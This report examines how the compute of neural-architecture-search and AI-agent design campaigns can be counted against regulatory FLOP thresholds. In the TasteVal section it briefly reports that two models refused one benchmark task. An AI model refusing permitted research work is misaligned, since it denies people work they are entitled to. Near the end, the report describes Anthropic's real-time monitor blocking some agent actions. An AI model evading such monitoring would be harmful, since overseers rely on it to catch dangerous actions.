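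For the jets, Weitz and colleagues synthesized two designs. The smaller one responds in 50 nanoseconds and uses 34,472 lookup tables, compared with 105 nanoseconds and 155,080 tables for an existing hand-designed network. Before compression, it was about 1.5 percentage points less accurate than that network. The other design was slightly more accurate than the existing network, and the surrogate predicted that it would need 72 clock cycles compared with 184. After synthesis, it was slower than the existing network, at 140 nanoseconds. Weitz and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate's weakness led it to rank these two networks in the wrong order.

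The qubit search lowered the share of correct readings from 96.06% to 95.21% before compression. The final design uses fewer than half as many lookup tables as the existing network and cuts the delay from 19.35 to 12.9 nanoseconds. The search took hours, whereas engineers had spent months tuning by hand. Weitz and colleagues have not yet tested how much the results vary between repeated searches.

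Together the two projects used 59 A100-hours. Even at the chip's peak speed, that would be 6.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/150,000 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The true figure is far lower. A network in the jet search has at most about 30,000 weights, and each trial trains it three times on different parts of the data. Assuming 600,000 training jets, all 500 trials together used less than 10¹⁵ FLOP. Estimating from the jet search's 6 GPU-hours at 30% utilisation would give 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, over two thousand times too much, because such small networks leave most of the chip idle.

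### What a limit on the model leaves open

The hardware budget in SNAC-Pack concerns the FPGA, which does none of the training. The A100s that do the training have no limit except the number of trials. A parameter budget has the same gap. Even with a cap on tokens as well, the 6PD rule limits a campaign of n dense-transformer trials only to

C(campaign) ≤ n × 6 × P × D

plus the compute for proposing candidates. At 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per trial, as in the earlier worked example, about 8.3 million trials would reach 10²⁵ FLOP. On 10,000 H100 chips at 30% utilisation, that would take 39 days.

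A cap on n closes the gap if P and D also have caps. A cap on GPU-hours closes it without either. With G the number of GPU-hours and H the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second,

C(campaign) ≤ G × 3,600 × H

This ceiling assumes 100% utilisation, the maximum possible, so calculating it requires the chip type but no estimate of actual utilisation. A million GPU-hours allow at most 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP on A100s and 3.6 × 10²⁴ on H100s.

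A stricter limit on the model can increase the search's compute. *AgenticPruner* (Esmat, Banisharif and Jannesari, 2026) describes a program that shrinks an existing image network until one use of it takes a target number of multiply-accumulate operations. A language model proposes which parts to cut, and the program fine-tunes (briefly retrains) every candidate that falls within a set tolerance of the target. The search for a smaller ResNet-50 took 12.8 GPU-hours with a tolerance of ±20% and 38.6 with a tolerance of ±1%, because more attempts missed the narrower range.

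### Three ways to state a campaign's budget

*Resource-constrained Neural Architecture Search on Language Models* (Paraskeva, Reis and colleagues, 2024) gives its compute limit as about 4,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips. The team searched for variants of DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters that was already small and old at the time. Every candidate trained for four epochs (passes through the data), which took about 15 hours on two chips. The better half then trained for another eight epochs, which took about 40 hours. In the third and last generation, all candidates trained for the extra eight epochs so that the team could check whether early scores predicted later ones.

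The search produced 44 models, of which 32 finished training and 12 stopped early. The published times give a total of 44 × 15 × 2 + 32 × 40 × 2 = 3,880 GPU-hours, close to the stated 4,000. Paraskeva and colleagues also used an unstated number of GPU-hours for development and preliminary analysis, so the 4,000 covers only the search.

*Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning* caps its "compute budget" at 100 or 150 full trainings. This makes methods easy to compare on one task, but it doesn't measure compute, because one full training could take a minute or a month. In the main tests, the search looked up candidates' scores in published tables instead of training them. One of these tables covers 423,624 architectures that other researchers had trained three times each. The budget also excludes training the model that predicts scores. For a practical test on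 heart recordings, the paper does report hardware time, 7.7 GPU-days or about 185 GPU-hours.

Esmat and colleagues set no GPU-hour budget but itemise what they used. Shrinking four networks took 195.4 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H200: 67.4 (34.5%) for the search and 128.0 for the final training of the chosen designs. The search's share is more than four times the paper's own estimate, which puts it at less than 8% of total training time. The estimate assumes five candidates per network, each fine-tuned for five epochs on 30% of the data. In practice, the program fine-tuned 20 to 22 candidates for three of the four networks, and each ResNet-50 candidate took about 55 minutes, compared with the 15–20 minutes the paper gives as typical.

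The 195.4 hours equal the combined time of the four main runs, so they exclude the runs that tested other language models, other tolerances and versions of the program with parts removed. The search times listed for those comparisons add up to about 345 hours on one chip, if each was a separate run.

| | Stated amount | Ceiling in FLOP | Outside the stated amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraskeva and colleagues | 4,000 A100-hours | 4.5 × 10²¹ | Development and preliminary tests |
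| *Dual Contrastive Learning* | 100 or 150 full trainings | None | Training of the predictor |
| Esmat and colleagues | 195.4 H200-hours | 7 × 10²⁰ | Comparison runs |
| Weitz and colleagues | 500 trials per search | None | Compression stage, surrogate |

The ceilings assume peak speeds of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the A100 and 10¹⁵ for the H200. A search can also have an energy budget. The evolutionary program in *Energy-Aware Metaheuristics* (Alba, Harada and Luque, 2026) subtracts the measured energy of each step from a fixed allowance and stops when none is left. The tests used small mathematical puzzles, not neural networks.

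### What a trial database records

A search program needs a record of past trials to select what to try next, so most campaigns produce one even when no law requires it. By default, Optuna stores each trial's number, the settings the program chose, the scores, the start and end times, and a status. Developers can add other fields.

None of the default fields gives the training compute. SNAC-Pack can store a count of bit operations for each candidate, but this measures the compute for running the finished network on one input, not for training it. The default record also lacks the type, number and utilisation of the chips. It doesn't show that one jet trial consists of three training runs, because that setting is in a separate configuration file.

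Someone who has the database, the configuration file, the code and the dataset can still calculate the FLOP, because the settings define each network and the configuration gives the number of passes through the data. Start and end times allow a rougher estimate. In the qubit search, each trial ran on its own chip, so the trial durations should add up to roughly the 30 GPU-hours. Paraskeva and colleagues trained each model on two chips, so adding up their trial durations would give only half the GPU-hours.

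A trial database records only the trials that workers report to it. If a team tests its search on a few dozen candidates, corrects an error and starts again with an empty database, the new file omits the earlier trials. It also omits candidates trained by hand and the retraining of the winning design. SNAC-Pack also exports a summary of the Pareto front with the settings of selected designs. A team that kept only this export would lose the record of most of the 500 trials.

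The developer normally holds the database. A SQLite database is an ordinary file that anyone with write access can edit or delete. It can help a developer add up a campaign's compute, but it is weak evidence if the developer is dishonest. A computing centre or cloud provider has separate records of the chips it assigned.

### Failed and stopped trials

Optuna gives each trial one of five statuses: waiting, running, complete, pruned or failed. A trial is pruned when the program stops a weak candidate early, and its record keeps any scores reported up to that point. A trial fails if its code crashes or its score is not a valid number, as can happen when training becomes unstable. If the whole machine goes down, no worker is left to update the record. The trial may then stay marked as running indefinitely, with no end time, unless the developer has turned on detection of lost workers.

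An analyst who counts only completed trials can therefore undercount the compute. The 12 models that Paraskeva and colleagues stopped early took about 360 GPU-hours, 9% of the search. Training became unstable for two more models in the last generation, and a model that goes through both phases takes about 110 GPU-hours whether or not it is usable.

The share can be much larger. In *CAPS*, Kontaxakis, Sacharidis and colleagues (2026) ran an AutoML program on ten tasks for five hours each and sorted the roughly 3,000 candidates by speed and accuracy. Candidates that were both slower and less accurate than average made up 14% of the total but took 30 of the 50 hours. This group includes an unreported number of candidates that ran out of time or memory. Most candidates were conventional statistical models, so the 60% may not hold for searches over large neural networks. But a candidate that hits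 a time limit has used all the time it was allowed, so a record that omits failures would leave out some of the longest trials.

### Energy trackers

Some developers also run software that estimates the electricity use and carbon emissions of their experiments. A widely used example is CodeCarbon, which a developer adds to a training program with a few lines of code. It reads the power draw of NVIDIA chips through the manufacturer's software and that of Intel processors through built-in counters. In the version that Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, tested, the calculation is

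E = (E(GPU) + E(processor) + E(memory)) × PUE

PUE is the factor for cooling and other data-centre overhead. CodeCarbon assumes that memory draws 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes, rather than measuring it. It then multiplies the energy by the local grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour.

Kocher and colleagues trained search candidates on a server with four H100s and compared CodeCarbon's estimate, before the PUE factor, with readings from an external power meter. The estimate was up to 10.3% too low. It would have been further off if two errors had not partly cancelled. CodeCarbon assumed that the server's 2,000 gigabytes of memory drew 750 watts, when the true figure was 12, but it left out fans, power supplies and other parts, which drew at least 783 watts.

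Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, found a larger error on a desktop workstation, where CodeCarbon's estimates for 50 image and language models were consistently 20–30% below the readings of a cheap plug-in meter. He measured models in use, not in training, and on a single machine, so neither study establishes how accurate the tool is across a large cluster. Fischer also tested the simpler method of multiplying a chip's rated power by the running time, and its errors ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. Esmat and colleagues used this method to estimate 136.8 kilowatt-hours, which is 700 watts times 195.4 hours.

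Settings and access rights also affect energy measurements. CodeCarbon can track a whole machine or only one process. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) uses the process setting, which leaves out the considerable power that a server with eight H100s draws when idle. Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence note in *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026) that reading a processor's energy counters on Linux typically requires administrator rights, which users of shared machines often lack.

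Power readings can also be less accurate for short trials. Kocher and colleagues tested nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool for reading a chip's power. Each training epoch lasted about 12 seconds and the program requested ten readings per second, but in 39% of epochs the tool returned ten readings or fewer in total. Its correlation with the power meter was 0.64 for single epochs and 0.99 for complete trainings. The fault disappeared when the team read the power through the underlying software library, which CodeCarbon also uses.

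Errors of 10–30% would be small compared with those in many compute estimates, but energy is a different quantity from FLOP. When Kocher and colleagues trained on four chips at once, the chips' power draw had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how busy they were. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues likewise find that operation counts can be an unreliable guide to energy use. So a regulator can't reliably convert a campaign's kilowatt-hours into FLOP. The other fields in a tracker's log are more useful. CodeCarbon also records the chip model, the number of chips and the running time, which are enough to calculate the ceiling on FLOP that a trial database alone can't provide.

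## Design campaigns run by AI agents

In most of the searches described so far, new designs came from random changes to old ones. Many newer search programs use a language model to write the changes instead. The model reads the code and scores of earlier candidates, then writes a new version. A candidate can therefore be anything the model can program, whereas older searches combined operations from a fixed set. A model that works like this over many steps, running experiments and reading the results, is usually called an agent.

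### AlphaEvolve

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve uses a language model in the usual evolutionary loop. An engineer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. The system sends earlier programs and a prompt from a pool to the language model, which writes changes to the code in place of random mutations. The system then compiles and scores the result, and keeps only correct programs with top scores.

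The system can keep the population varied by evolving separate groups of programs in parallel, or by saving the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

The evaluator affects how much compute a campaign uses and what that compute is used for. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve searched for mathematical constructions. Scoring a construction involves running a program and checking its output, but not training a network, so the language model may account for most of the compute. When the candidates are neural networks, scoring each one requires a training run.

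*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, also lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication kernels among AlphaEvolve's uses. Kernels are the low-level routines that run an operation on a chip. A faster kernel shortens a training run by raising utilisation, usually without changing the number of FLOP. The developer can then train a larger model in the same number of GPU-hours. A FLOP threshold will count that extra training, but not the gain from a better architecture.

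### Agents that design architectures

ASI-Arch, a system from Shanghai, designs models with linear attention, a variant of attention whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* that it ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 architectures that they class as state of the art. The best one's improvement over DeltaNet, an existing design, was nearly three times that of Mamba2, another well-known design.

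The abstract gives the number of experiments but not the GPU-hours. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), a later system from an overlapping team, covers training data and training algorithms as well as architectures, and each architecture it evaluates takes hours of GPU training. If we assume that each ASI-Arch experiment took ten GPU-hours, the total would be about 17,700 GPU-hours. Even on H100s at peak speed, that is 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/150 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

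*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a smaller campaign with larger models. Sixteen agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, share a budget of 80 research iterations. Up to eight work in parallel, but they take turns proposing ideas to avoid repeating each other. The search trains models with about 150 million parameters, not counting the lookup tables for words, and the team then enlarges the best design to 1.3 billion parameters.

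If every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the 6PD rule would give 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for one trial, 2.2 × 10²⁰ for all 80 trials and 2.0 × 10²⁰ for the enlarged model. The search and the final run would then use about the same amount of compute, because compute grows with the square of model size when tokens grow in proportion to parameters. One run at 1.3 billion parameters therefore uses as much compute as 75 runs at 150 million.

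A third group of programs is named after autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. *ConflictGuide* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which a coding agent edits the training code, trains the model for a fixed time and keeps the edit if the score improves. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues follows much the same pattern, with ten-minute experiments.

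It is hard to say how much compute such designs save at larger scale. ASI-Arch's main result is a gain in quality over a baseline. Measuring a compute saving would require training both designs at several sizes and finding how much more compute the baseline needs to reach the same quality. Google's chatbot Meena, which used the Evolved Transformer, is a clearer case of a design found by search that worked well in a much larger model.

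### Two compute bills

An agent-run campaign uses compute to train and score candidates, and to run the language model's inference, the computation that produces its text. Different companies often bill for these two uses. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source alternative to AlphaEvolve, notes that such systems typically rely on very large closed models and considerable compute. A team that uses a closed model pays the model's developer or a cloud provider by the token, and trains the candidates on its own or rented chips.

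The records are split in the same way. The company that rents out the chips knows the GPU-hours, and the company that serves the model knows the tokens. The team running the campaign can see both bills, but it usually can't convert the tokens into FLOP, because developers of closed models rarely disclose the number of active parameters.

Some candidates use tokens but no training compute. ASI-Evolve reports that linear-attention designs have many hard constraints that are easy to violate, and a program may reject a faulty candidate before training begins.

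*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems design experiments, reports costs that suggest language models can cost more than GPU time. A run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $282 on average, with GPU time priced at $2.50 an hour. Each run may use up to 40 hours of busy time on one H100. If the GPU charge covers only those hours, it is at most $100, which leaves at least $182, or about two-thirds of the total, for language models. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, the language model accounted for 22% of the cost.

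Language models can account for a very different share of a campaign's compute than of its cost. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, the $182 spent on language models buys 18 million tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process them. The 40 H100-hours, at 30% utilisation, add 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On these assumptions, the language models account for two-thirds of the cost but only about 8% of the compute. A larger model or cheaper tokens would raise their share of the compute.

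### How the language-model stages run in parallel

Language-model work can run on parallel workers, much as training does. *FlashEvolve* (Hu, Lu et al., 2026) speeds up programs that improve an agent's prompts, memory or code without changing any model's weights, so all the language-model compute in these campaigns is inference. Each step has three main stages: the model tries the current version on some tasks, proposes a new version after reading the results, and evaluates it. A few long answers hold up everything else, as the slowest items do in a synchronous architecture search.

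FlashEvolve puts a queue between the stages and gives each stage its own workers, so a new proposal can start while others are still in evaluation. It moves workers towards slow stages and can send a promising candidate onward before its evaluation is complete. On a single H100 running Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, these changes raised proposals per minute by an average factor of 3.5 across four tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, accessed over the internet, the factor was 4.9.

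The drawback is that some work is out of date by the time it reaches the front of the queue, because the population has changed. FlashEvolve labels each item with the version of the population it came from, and can then let old items through, discard them, or have the language model adapt them. Discarding an item wastes the tokens already used on it, and adapting it uses more.

The published speeds also show that GPU-hours are a poor guide to inference compute. On one instruction-following task, the synchronous program generated 963 tokens per second and FlashEvolve generated 2,688. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this is about 1.5% and 4% of the H100's peak. True utilisation is higher because these figures leave out the compute for reading prompts, but an analyst who assumed the 30% typical of training runs could still overestimate inference compute several times over.

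Tokens per proposal vary even more than in the searches that Oved and colleagues replayed. In the synchronous program, the same model on the same chip generated about 30,000 tokens per proposal on the instruction task but fewer than 400 on a question-answering task. Both figures are tokens per minute divided by proposals per minute.

### How 2026 papers report compute

Xu, Zou and colleagues budget their searches by number of proposals. They changed the autoresearch loop so that, after a first phase, the agent also sees measurements of two desirable behaviours that tend to conflict, such as fitting the data and knowing when to be uncertain. Most searches had 100 proposals in the first phase. The team then continued each search twice from the same point, once with the extra measurements and once without, usually for 100 more proposals each time. Over three repeats, a model with this standard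 budget took 900 proposals. The extra measurements lowered the error by up to 28% compared with the plain loop.

A budget of proposals, like a cap on full trainings, does not determine total compute. The five models in the study range from a 100-unit network that predicts time series to a fluid-flow simulator with 328.5 million parameters in the final evaluation. The two versions of the loop may also use different numbers of tokens, since one agent gets more to read. To convert the budget into FLOP, an analyst would need the operations or chip time of each trial, the number of tokens used by the main coding agent (Claude Opus 4.6), and that model's active parameter count.

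In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) set their budgets in hours on a named chip. Their agents write programs that optimise gravitational-wave detectors in a physics simulator, so the candidates are search procedures rather than neural networks. The finished method reached a mean loss of 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best standard optimiser. The final test allowed four hours on one H100 for each of eight detectors, or 32 GPU-hours in total.

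Development used more compute. Testing one procedure for choosing a starting point took up to two hours for each of eight detectors, this time on an RTX 4090, a chip made for gaming computers. The team tried 16 combinations of search method, language model and reference optimiser, so a single pass through all of them could take up to 256 GPU-hours. Feng and colleagues describe this figure as a budget, not a measurement, and it excludes the rounds that developed the optimiser. They chose not to combine the hours on the two chips into one total because the conversion would depend on how fast the simulator runs on each.

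Counting operations would avoid that problem. The software counts completed simulator evaluations, so an analyst could calculate the FLOP for one evaluation and multiply by that count. For the H100 test, the chip's 16-bit peak speed gives an upper limit of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The true figure is probably much lower, since physics simulators often need higher-precision arithmetic, which the chip performs more slowly. These figures exclude the language models that wrote the procedures, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and the accounting doesn't include their token counts.

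In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) report compute in the most detail. They trained a model that checks whether a document supports a claim. A loop then found the types of error the model handled worst, had GPT-4o-mini write new examples of them, and retrained the model on those examples. The paper lists GPU-hours by run and by chip, about 130 in total. The last of four rounds used 72 of those hours, but the average score on four tests was the same as after the second round.

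Yuan and colleagues state that their energy figures leave out idle time, setup and failed runs, and they mark the use of GPT-4o-mini as "not estimated". The list also appears incomplete, because it has one reinforcement-learning run of 350 steps, while the paper compares two such runs with different reward schemes. The carbon estimate for the full pipeline is 12 kilograms in a caption but 28 kilograms in the table beneath it, and the table's figure fits the stated method.

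| | What the team reports | What a conversion to FLOP needs |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Zou and colleagues | Proposals | FLOP or chip time per trial; tokens; size of the language model |
| Feng and colleagues | Time limits on named chips | FLOP per simulation and number of simulations; tokens; size of the language models |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPU-hours per run on named chips | Utilisation; hours of unlisted runs; tokens; size of GPT-4o-mini |

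Two of the papers name their chips, so readers can calculate an upper limit on the compute used in the hours they list. They would need more data to calculate a limit from the proposal budget. In all three cases, the teams could probably recover most of the missing numbers from their logs and bills, but only the companies that built the closed models could supply those models' sizes.

### How efficiently agents experiment

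A search that picks its experiments well needs fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, built TasteVal to measure this skill separately from coding. The system under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in the results should come from how the Researcher chooses and interprets experiments.

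The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that the tasks don't end up in training data, but they publish one unused task. In that task, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens of web text in nine languages for a model with 33.5 million parameters. One training run takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP under the 6PD rule, so even at modest utilisation, 40 H100-hours are enough for hundreds of runs.

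Each attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours in total. Any time the chip shows activity counts as GPU time, so the budget limits compute but doesn't measure how much was used. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They used the same Coder and budgets, and at least two of them attempted each task. The best human attempt on each task is the baseline.

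Jaffe and Sherburn compare two attempts by measuring how soon the stronger one reached the weaker one's final score. If a model needs 20 GPU-hours to match the score the expert reached with the full 40, its compute multiplier is 2. They tested 20 models, with six attempts per task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is roughly like matching the expert's final score after 17 of the 40 GPU-hours.

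The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any single model, because results vary widely between tasks.

The benchmark was itself a large campaign. Twenty models made six attempts at each of eight tasks, except for one task that two of the models refused, for a total of nearly 950 attempts. At up to 40 hours each, these could have used about 38,000 H100-hours, or at most 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total and 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per attempt.

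### What rising efficiency does to a fixed threshold

Suppose a law set a threshold on the total compute of a design campaign. If experimental efficiency doubles every d months, the compute needed to reach a given result after t months is

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/d)

With d = 3, a campaign that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 6 × 10²³ a year later, one-sixteenth as much. Across the interval around the doubling time, that fraction ranges from about 1/5 to 1/130. With the older doubling time of 14 months, it would be a little over half.

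Campaigns won't necessarily shrink as a result, because a developer may well use the saved compute for more experiments and stay above the threshold. But a campaign just under the threshold would achieve more each year, so the rule would gradually miss work it was meant to catch. A regulator could lower the threshold on a schedule. With a doubling time of three months, it would have to cut the threshold tenfold every ten months, and the evidence is too thin to fix such a schedule in advance.

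Developers could also replace training compute with inference. TasteVal's GPU budget does not include the Researcher's own tokens, so the 2.3-fold gain is only in experimental compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and the total cost rose by 53%. The interval for that factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no gain, but efficiency also rose across the model's ordinary effort settings. A threshold that counted only the trials would encourage this substitution, so a rule on campaign compute would probably have to count the tokens as well.

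The three-month doubling is not a reliable forecast for real design campaigns. The tasks fit on one H100 and have fast, clean scores, whereas large developers run many experiments in parallel and often have to work out for themselves what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. However, the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts in the baseline had been able to see their scores.

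The models also made their gains mostly by tuning and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI system to classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either.

The quality of the final result, regardless of how quickly a model reached it, has doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. A regulator who cares about what a campaign can achieve with a full budget might reasonably give this trend more weight. By that measure, a fixed threshold would become outdated over years instead of months.

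## What AI companies spend on development beyond the final run

The campaigns described so far used a tiny fraction of the compute available to a leading AI company. Such companies rarely publish their internal searches, but some evidence exists on their total development compute, which is all the compute they use for research and development, including the final training run.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the final training runs behind released models accounted for less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at each of three companies.

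| | Period of spending | Development compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. A full-size model that a company trains and then abandons is a discarded branch, and its cost is included here along with the cost of ten-minute tests.

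### Where the figures come from

MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026, disclosed their spending on research and development compute in their share-offering documents. The documents did not cover all of 2025, so Denain and Wu used the latest twelve months available. They matched this spending with the models each company released in a twelve-month window starting one quarter later, because a developer pays for training some months before a model comes out. For MiniMax, the release window was calendar year 2025.

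OpenAI's row is weaker evidence. It comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which also published the comparison, and not from audited accounts.

None of the companies reported the cost of its final runs. Denain and Wu started from estimates of each model's training FLOP, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted them to dollars:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (H × U × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

H and U are again the chip's peak speed and utilisation. For most models, they used the 16-bit peak of NVIDIA's H800 chip, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. They assumed a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. On these assumptions, 10²⁴ FLOP cost between $1.2 million (35% utilisation at $1.50) and $5.6 million (15% at $3.00).

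To reflect this uncertainty in their results, Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of utilisation and price. They applied the same two values to all models in each draw because they reasoned that both depend mainly on the market and the period. Errors in these values therefore don't average out across models.

Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets a score, is harder to price because it keeps chips less busy. The article's main text gives a utilisation of 5–20% for this stage, but its appendix gives 1–10%. Using the appendix's range roughly triples the estimated cost of the same number of FLOP, so the difference could matter for models that undergo a lot of reinforcement learning.

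The least certain estimate is for Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video generator. Denain and Wu put its training cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million, or 4% to 36% of MiniMax's development spending. Without the Hailuo models, final training's share of MiniMax's development spending falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. They call this a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final training from the numerator but couldn't remove its experiments from the denominator.

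Z.ai's share is probably a little too high. Its documents list fees for rented computing but not the cost of research on its own hardware, which would increase the total.

The errors are large, but they would have to be much larger to reverse the finding. Z.ai's final runs would need to have cost four times the estimate to make up half of its development spending.

### From dollars back to operations

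A share of spending is not a share of FLOP, as Denain and Wu stress. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so they tend to use chips less fully than a final run does. If s is the final runs' share of spending, U their utilisation and V the utilisation of everything else, their share of the operations is

s × U ÷ (s × U + (1 − s) × V)

provided that both kinds of work pay the same price per chip-hour. If experiments reach half the utilisation of final runs, the final runs' share rises to about 17% at OpenAI, 22% at Z.ai and 37% at MiniMax. For final runs to make up half of the operations, the other work would need to run at about a ninth of their utilisation at OpenAI, a seventh at Z.ai and three-tenths at MiniMax.

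Some workloads could have gaps that wide. Generating synthetic data is inference, and in the FlashEvolve tests text generation ran at only a few per cent of a chip's peak speed. But it seems unlikely that all of OpenAI's other development work ran that inefficiently.

The spending figures allow a rough estimate of total FLOP. If each GPU-hour cost $2 and every chip ran at 20% of the H800's peak speed, MiniMax's development compute comes to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The final runs of all its 2025 models together come to 1.1 × 10²⁵, so at most one of them can have reached the threshold. Z.ai's figures are 7.7 × 10²⁵ for all development and just under 10²⁵ for the final runs combined. The same assumptions put OpenAI's 2024 development compute at about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though they fit its mix of chips less well.

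These totals could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but they still show that the compute a company uses for development in a year can be well above a threshold while most or all of its models stay below it.

### What followers can skip

Denain and Wu expected companies trailing the frontier to devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. A follower can read papers, hear rumours, study a rival's model or train on its output, and so avoid many of the experiments the leader had to run.

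MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because there are only three companies and the error bars are wide.

The idea matters for counting compute even if the evidence is thin. If a threshold included the compute used to design a model, the leading company would have to report its searches, while a follower with an equally capable model might have almost no such compute to report.

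### Anthropic's figures for July and August 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic gave more detail than its competitors about how it divides its research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

For the first measure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on Epoch AI's six-level scale. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction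 while people only supervise.

Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work by August, up from below 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, and none of it was fully autonomous. Claude did both the research and the grading, so these percentages need outside checks. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its data.

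In the week from 13 to 20 July, safety research received about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for the part of that research that AI carried out. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they exclude work that serves both safety and capability, and the separate compute for safety classifiers, the programs that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. It adds that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so a share of compute is a poor measure of effort.

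EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes the 12% as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work. This conflicts with IT之家's account and is probably a misreading, though such a figure would be very useful for estimating the size of automated campaigns.

The two safety percentages suggest an upper limit on the share of compute used for AI-driven research. Safety work done by AI is part of all safety work, so 12% of the compute for AI-driven research can't exceed 6% of the total. If both percentages refer to the same kind of compute, AI-driven research used at most about half of it, and possibly far less.

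Anthropic also keeps detailed records of what its agents do. It analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, and its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000 of them. The company keeps these logs to catch dangerous actions, but similar logs could help it work out which experiments an agent started and how much chip time each used.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic also said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less training compute than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in US rules. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* attributes the statement to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer.

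According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier of AI capability, that some used far less than that, and that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. He credits algorithmic improvements with much of the recent progress.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

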